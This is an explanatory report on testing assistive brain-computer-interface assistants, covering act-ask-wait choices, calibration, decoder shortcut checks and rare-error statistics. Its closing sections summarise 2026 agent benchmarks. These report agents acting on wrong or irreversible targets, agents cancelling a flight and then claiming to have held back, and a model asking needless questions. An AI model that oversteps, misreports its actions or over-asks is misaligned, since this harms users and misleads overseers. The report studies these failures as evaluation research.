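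Users also adapt to the assistant while it learns about them. Gao and colleagues replayed recordings of people's gaze and showed that they had adjusted it to suit X2T in particular. X2T did better on gaze recorded while people used X2T than on gaze recorded while they used the original decoder, and the original decoder could not use the X2T recordings as well as X2T did.

In that study the adjustment helped, but it can also hide a fault. Suppose the decoder reads every gaze as slightly too far right, and the user learns to look to the left of the cup. The log then records success, and the assistant learns that looking left of the cup means "cup". If an update later removes the fault, the user has to unlearn the habit. Small updates give the user time to adapt, and keeping the previous version lets them go back. An occasional short cued task would also show whether the user still looks at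 the things they want.

### Rewards for asking little and pleasing quickly

A designer who finds questions annoying may set the penalty for asking too high. In the first cup example, the penalty is 0.1, and asking is the best choice when p is between 17% and 87.5%. If the reward subtracts 0.3 instead, the value of asking falls to 0.5 + 0.2p, and asking is best only between 50% and 62.5%. At 70%, the assistant would fetch the cup without asking. Its designers would see fewer questions and faster service, but they would notice the extra mistakes only if users corrected them.

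Rewarding quick approval has a similar effect. If an action counts as a success when the user accepts it within a few seconds, the assistant learns to offer whatever is easiest to accept, such as a ready-made "I am in pain". Slow communicators are most at risk, because their objections are likely to arrive after the deadline. Designers can reduce the problem by giving the reward later, for example after the user has reviewed a few of the day's messages in the evening, without time pressure.

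## Testing whether the judgement is sound

Decoding accuracy, the share of commands an assistant interprets correctly, is a poor test of its judgement because it treats every mistake as equally bad. Suppose assistants A and B each get 90 of 100 commands right. Eighty of the commands move a robot arm and 20 send a message. A's ten mistakes are all wrong reaches, which take ten seconds each to reverse, and it spends six seconds asking before it sends each message. Its mistakes and questions take less than four minutes in total. B never asks, and its ten mistakes are all messages sent to the wrong person. If each takes ten minutes to sort out, they take 100 minutes.

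### Measures for acting, asking and waiting

The invented results below cover ten hours of use, during which an assistant detected a possible request for the cup 100 times. They use the utilities from the first cup example. The assistant's probabilities are accurate, and it reads every answer correctly.

| Goal probability | Moments | User wanted the cup | Assistant's choice | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
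| 95% | 20 | 19 | Act | Act |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | Act | Ask |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | Ask | Ask |
| 10% | 20 | 2 | Ask | Wait |
| 5% | 20 | 1 | Wait | Wait |

The assistant fetched an unwanted cup five times, or 0.5 false activations per hour. It missed one of the 48 real requests. Of its 40 questions, the 20 it asked at 10% were needless, because waiting had a higher expected value. A question is not needless just because the user answers no. At 50%, half the answers were no, but asking was still the best choice.

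If fetching takes 10 seconds, a question adds 6, and a missed command makes the user wait 30 seconds before trying again, the average time to a correct result over the 48 real requests is 12 seconds. Timing has to continue after a failed attempt until the user gets the cup, or an unreliable assistant will look fast.

The utility lost is the expected value of the best choice minus that of the assistant's choice. At 80%, acting is worth 0.80 and asking is worth 0.86, so acting 20 times loses 1.2. At 10%, asking is worth 0.72 and waiting is worth 0.76, so asking 20 times loses another 0.8. The total loss of 2.0 is the same as from asking the user 20 pointless questions.

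| Measure | This assistant | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| False activations per hour | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Missed commands | 1 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Needless questions | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Average time to a wanted cup | 12 s | 15 s |
| Total utility | 81.0 | 83.0 |

The best policy misses more commands and takes longer, so a designer who looked only at those two measures would choose the worse assistant. An assistant that always knew what the user wanted would score 89.6. Better judgement could therefore recover 2.0 of the 8.6 missing points, and recovering the rest would require a clearer signal.

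If the system can undo its actions, BCI, Decoded recommends also counting the correct commands it reverses and the corrections that come too late.

### Error rates at different thresholds

A designer can lower an assistant's error rate simply by making it act less often. A risk-coverage curve shows this trade-off at every threshold. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines coverage as the share of cases that a system does not reject, and selective risk as the error rate among those cases. If the assistant above acted without asking whenever p reached a given threshold, the curve would be:

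| Threshold for acting | Coverage | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 5% |
| 80% | 40% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 60% | 25% |
| 10% | 80% | 41% |
| 5% | 100% | 52% |

If the probabilities carried no information, the error rate would be 52% at every coverage. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules, uses this kind of baseline. It also reports the coverage a system can reach at a chosen level of risk. A designer who accepts a 5% error rate could let the cup assistant act in 20% of moments.

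Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) objects to combining the thresholds this way, and to the usual practice of counting all errors equally. For the cup assistant, the area would include the error rate from acting on a 5% chance, which no sensible designer would allow. Spilled tea would also count the same as an unwanted empty cup.

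### Finding out where the success comes from

An assistant can score well on a test without using the user's signal. If 90% of the requests are for water, an assistant that always brings water is 90% accurate. The most direct check is to remove the signal and see whether the results change.

*Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) applied this check to an influential method for decoding the words a person hears from MEG. The method cuts a three-second window from the recording at the start of each word and decodes all the windows in a sentence together. Because neighbouring windows overlap, a network can infer how long each word lasted, which helps identify the word. On 50 common words, the decoder reached 22.3% accuracy with real recordings and 22.0% with an artificial signal that contained no brain activity. The same test suggests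 that timing explains little of the performance of another decoder, Brain2Qwerty.

They then built a decoder that handles each word separately, and combined it with a language model. Its input was five MEG responses to each word from one person, and the program knew when each word began. The messages were short requests of the kind a patient might make, with a vocabulary of 92 words:

| Input | Words wrong |
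|---|---|
| Language model alone | 74% |
| Brain signal alone | 74% |
| Both | 37% |
| Language model with brain responses shuffled between words | 88% |
| Language model with noise | 97% |

The low error rate therefore depended on the right brain response. The shuffled responses are better evidence of this than the noise, because a decoder may fail on noise only because it is unlike anything in its training data, as *Brain-to-Language Decoding* points out. Success without a brain signal is easier to interpret, since it shows that the decoder is using a shortcut. In *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model given noise of the same length as the real recordings ranked the right answer first 66.3% of the time. That rate fell to near chance when every window had the same length and the test contained no material from training.

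What a noise test shows also depends on whether the noise is used in training or only in testing. *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2025) trained a decoder normally and then tested it on noise, which shows whether that decoder uses the signal. Training a new decoder on a meaningless signal shows how much it can learn from everything other than the signal. A tester can also shuffle signals for a robot arm by replaying a user's gaze from one trial in another while leaving the objects where they are. If the arm fetches the right object as often as it did with the original gaze, the gaze isn't helping it choose.

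Another test is to have users make unlikely requests, and to report those results separately. When Jayalath and Parker Jones told the language model that the messages came from a patient, the error rate fell from 55% to 37%. The same hint could cause more errors for a patient who wants to talk about football.

The tester should also leave the user's true goal off the assistant's list of possible goals and report how often the assistant acts anyway instead of asking, waiting or choosing "something else".

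### New users, later sessions and broken sensors

A decoder that works for the people it was trained on may fail for someone new. When Sultan and colleagues tested their readiness gate on people whose data it had not been trained on, its response rate averaged 30%, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. For the transformer they compared it with, the standard deviation of the false-commit rate was about twice the average. Because a rate cannot be negative, a spread that wide means the false-commit rate was far above average for some people. Testers should therefore report the worst results as well as the mean.

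The tester should keep the original thresholds in later sessions, because adjusting them to the new data would hide the drift. The tester should also make sensors fail during commands as well as before them, since a camera can lose track of the user's eyes at any time. To test for tiredness, the user can repeat the same commands in the morning and the evening. To test changed surroundings, the tester might use a different lamp, add a second cup or have a carer talk nearby. Each test needs to count both missed commands and false activations.

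Calibration needs the same breakdown, because an average can hide a dangerous gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose an assistant reports 95% confidence for 1,000 actions, and 950 are right. Its expected calibration error is zero. But suppose 900 of the actions involve empty cups and the other 100 involve hot tea. If 882 of the actions with empty cups are right, only 68 of those with hot tea are. The assistant acts on the tea because its reported 95% is above the 94% threshold, but at the true 68%, acting is worth 0.36 and asking 0.84. The same problem can arise across users. If the assistant reports 95% confidence for two people who use it equally often, but is always right for one and right 90% of the time for the other, its confidence is accurate on average but too low for the first person and too high for the second.

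Checking each group separately takes more data. In 20 deliveries of tea, a decoder that is 95% accurate would make one mistake on average and one that is 85% accurate would make three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Until there are enough cases, the designer can require confirmation for actions where a mistake would do the most harm, regardless of the decoder's stated confidence.

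### Errors too rare for a short trial

Some false activations are harmful enough that even one in 1,000 hours may be too many. If they occur independently at that rate, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

P(none) = exp(−T ÷ 1,000)

A tester needs about 3,000 hours without a harmful false activation to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in 1,000 hours, because at that rate the chance of seeing none in 3,000 hours is about 5%. If one occurs, the requirement rises to about 4,700 hours. At Harrell's 9.5 hours a day, 3,000 hours would take one person more than ten months.

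By the same arithmetic, a ten-hour trial without an error rules out only rates above about one error every three hours. The trial is too short to show that an assistant meets the limit of one accidental exit from standby every four hours, which takes 12 error-free hours.

Pooling hours from many users makes testing faster but can hide one person's problem. Suppose 100 people each use an assistant for 30 hours without a harmful error. One of them could still have a signal that causes such an error every 30 hours on average, because that person would have a 37% chance of finishing the trial without one. The hours also have to resemble real use, including sleep, conversation and bad days. Replaying recordings can test a safety check against thousands of false activations in much less time, but it can't show how the user would react to the check.

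Monitoring after release can supply the missing hours. A thousand people using an assistant for eight hours a day produce 3,000 hours in less than half a day. If the true rate were one harmful error in 1,000 hours, there would be three errors in that period on average, and seven or more only about 3% of the time. Seven would be a good reason to pause the feature. A developer can begin with a few users and reversible actions, then add users and allow less reversible actions as error-free hours accumulate. The count should restart after any update to the decoder, since the earlier hours came from a different system. The count may also miss errors, because a user who cannot easily communicate may not be able to report them.

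Developers face little official pressure to publish such figures. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, makes recommendations on laboratory tests and clinical study design in *Implanted Brain-Computer Interface (BCI) Devices for Patients with Paralysis or Amputation* (2021). The document has a section on clinical performance testing, but its recommendations are nonbinding and concern implants rather than EEG headsets or software assistants. The engineering association IEEE is still drafting a reporting standard, *Draft Trial-Use Standard for Reporting Standards for in vivo Neural Interface Research*, meant to make studies easier to reproduce and combine.

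### Published tests of when agents act

Several tests from 2026 examine the choice itself, though with language-model agents that read clear text. The most relevant, *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gave agents 69 software maintenance tasks, such as deleting old files or restarting a service. Each instruction had 32 versions, which combined four levels of clarity about the action, four about its target and two levels of potential harm from a mistake. The correct action stayed the same across all versions of a task.

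| | Target fully specified | Target vaguest |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | 71% | 60% |
| Wrong target, when it acted | 10% | 75% |
| Correct and within bounds, when it acted | 68% | 9% |

The agents acted only slightly less often when they had little idea what to act on, so the share of all runs in which they acted on a wrong target rose from about 7% to 45%. They also acted almost as often when the stakes were high, in 64.0% of runs where a mistake would spread to shared systems and be irreversible, compared with 65.5% where it would stay contained. Newer products may do better, because these agents used small or older models and ran without asking for permission, and only the wording conveyed the stakes.

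*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models and similarly found that agents held back no more reliably when a task would change something, such as a booking, than when it only required a report. The test used 263 pairs of tasks in which one version called for action and the other for refusing or asking. An agent scored only if it got both right, so always acting or always refusing scored zero. The best model scored 59.5%. Sometimes an agent acted and then claimed to have held back. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Testers therefore have to check what the agent did as well as its final message.

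A newer model made the opposite mistake, asking when it could have acted. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 4,320 planning problems. In half, one action was acceptable whatever the missing detail turned out to be. For example, the same flat might be the best choice whichever of two preferences mattered more. The other half required a question or a change to the request. GPT-6 Astra got 14% of the first half wrong and less than 1% of the second. It may have asked too much because, unlike Liu and colleagues' agents, it had no tools to act with and was given an explicit list of possible responses that included asking.

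The wording of a test can also change the result. On another set of paired problems, GPT-6 Astra got both problems right in 77% of pairs, and in 98% when the instructions spelled out what each kind of response should contain. Testers should therefore use the same instructions and software as the finished product.

Agents ask fewer questions when told that the user is busy. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from long tasks and ran agents on the altered tasks to see which omissions made them fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs when told the user was waiting to help, and 124 when told the user was a busy executive. It also asked more when the missing detail was essential. Replacing a detail with vague words such as "the file" could cause agents more trouble than deleting it, because they made confident but wrong assumptions. Decoder errors that look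 plausible may cause the same problem.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested research agents on increasingly vague queries and recorded whether each one asked about the missing information, made an assumption or didn't notice that anything was missing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* describes another benchmark, HiL-Bench, that penalises both asking too many questions and failing to ask for help.

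### A proposal for a staged test

A test for a general assistant could combine these ideas with a noisy signal. Nobody has yet validated the design proposed below.

The tester starts with an instruction that the user has confirmed through a clear channel, then degrades it in steps. The noise should imitate a real decoder, with plausible wrong words as well as missing letters. Because the tester adds the noise and sets how common each goal is, Bayes' rule gives the correct goal probability at every step. The assistant receives only the degraded signal and a description of the situation. With the utilities from the cup examples and reliable answers, it should choose as follows:

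| Goal probability | Empty cup | First cup example | Hot tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Act | Act | Act |
| 90% | Act | Act | Ask |
| 75% | Act | Ask | Ask |
| 40% | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| 10% | Wait | Wait | Wait |

An assistant that ignored stakes, as the coding agents did, would make the same choices in every column. One that asked about everything would fail in the top and bottom rows.

The tester should score the utility lost, not the number of cells that match. In the first cup example at 90%, asking instead of acting loses only 0.02, and a user with slightly different preferences might prefer to be asked. With hot tea at 40%, acting instead of asking loses 0.98. The tester can repeat the scoring with other utilities to check that the verdict doesn't depend on one set of numbers.

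The tester can then make the answers less reliable. In the first cup example, an assistant that reads only 80% of them correctly should act at 75% and wait at 40%, instead of asking at both. Further runs should include requests for something missing from the assistant's list and signals from a user who wants nothing.

It takes about 60 runs of each assistant to distinguish one that acts 90% of the time in a cell from one that acts 70% of the time, so the full table needs about 900 runs. Software can complete these with simulated signals. A person would need seven and a half hours at 30 seconds a run, so live sessions should concentrate on the cells where a wrong choice does the most harm. These sessions should be spread over several days and use harmless objects in place of hot tea.
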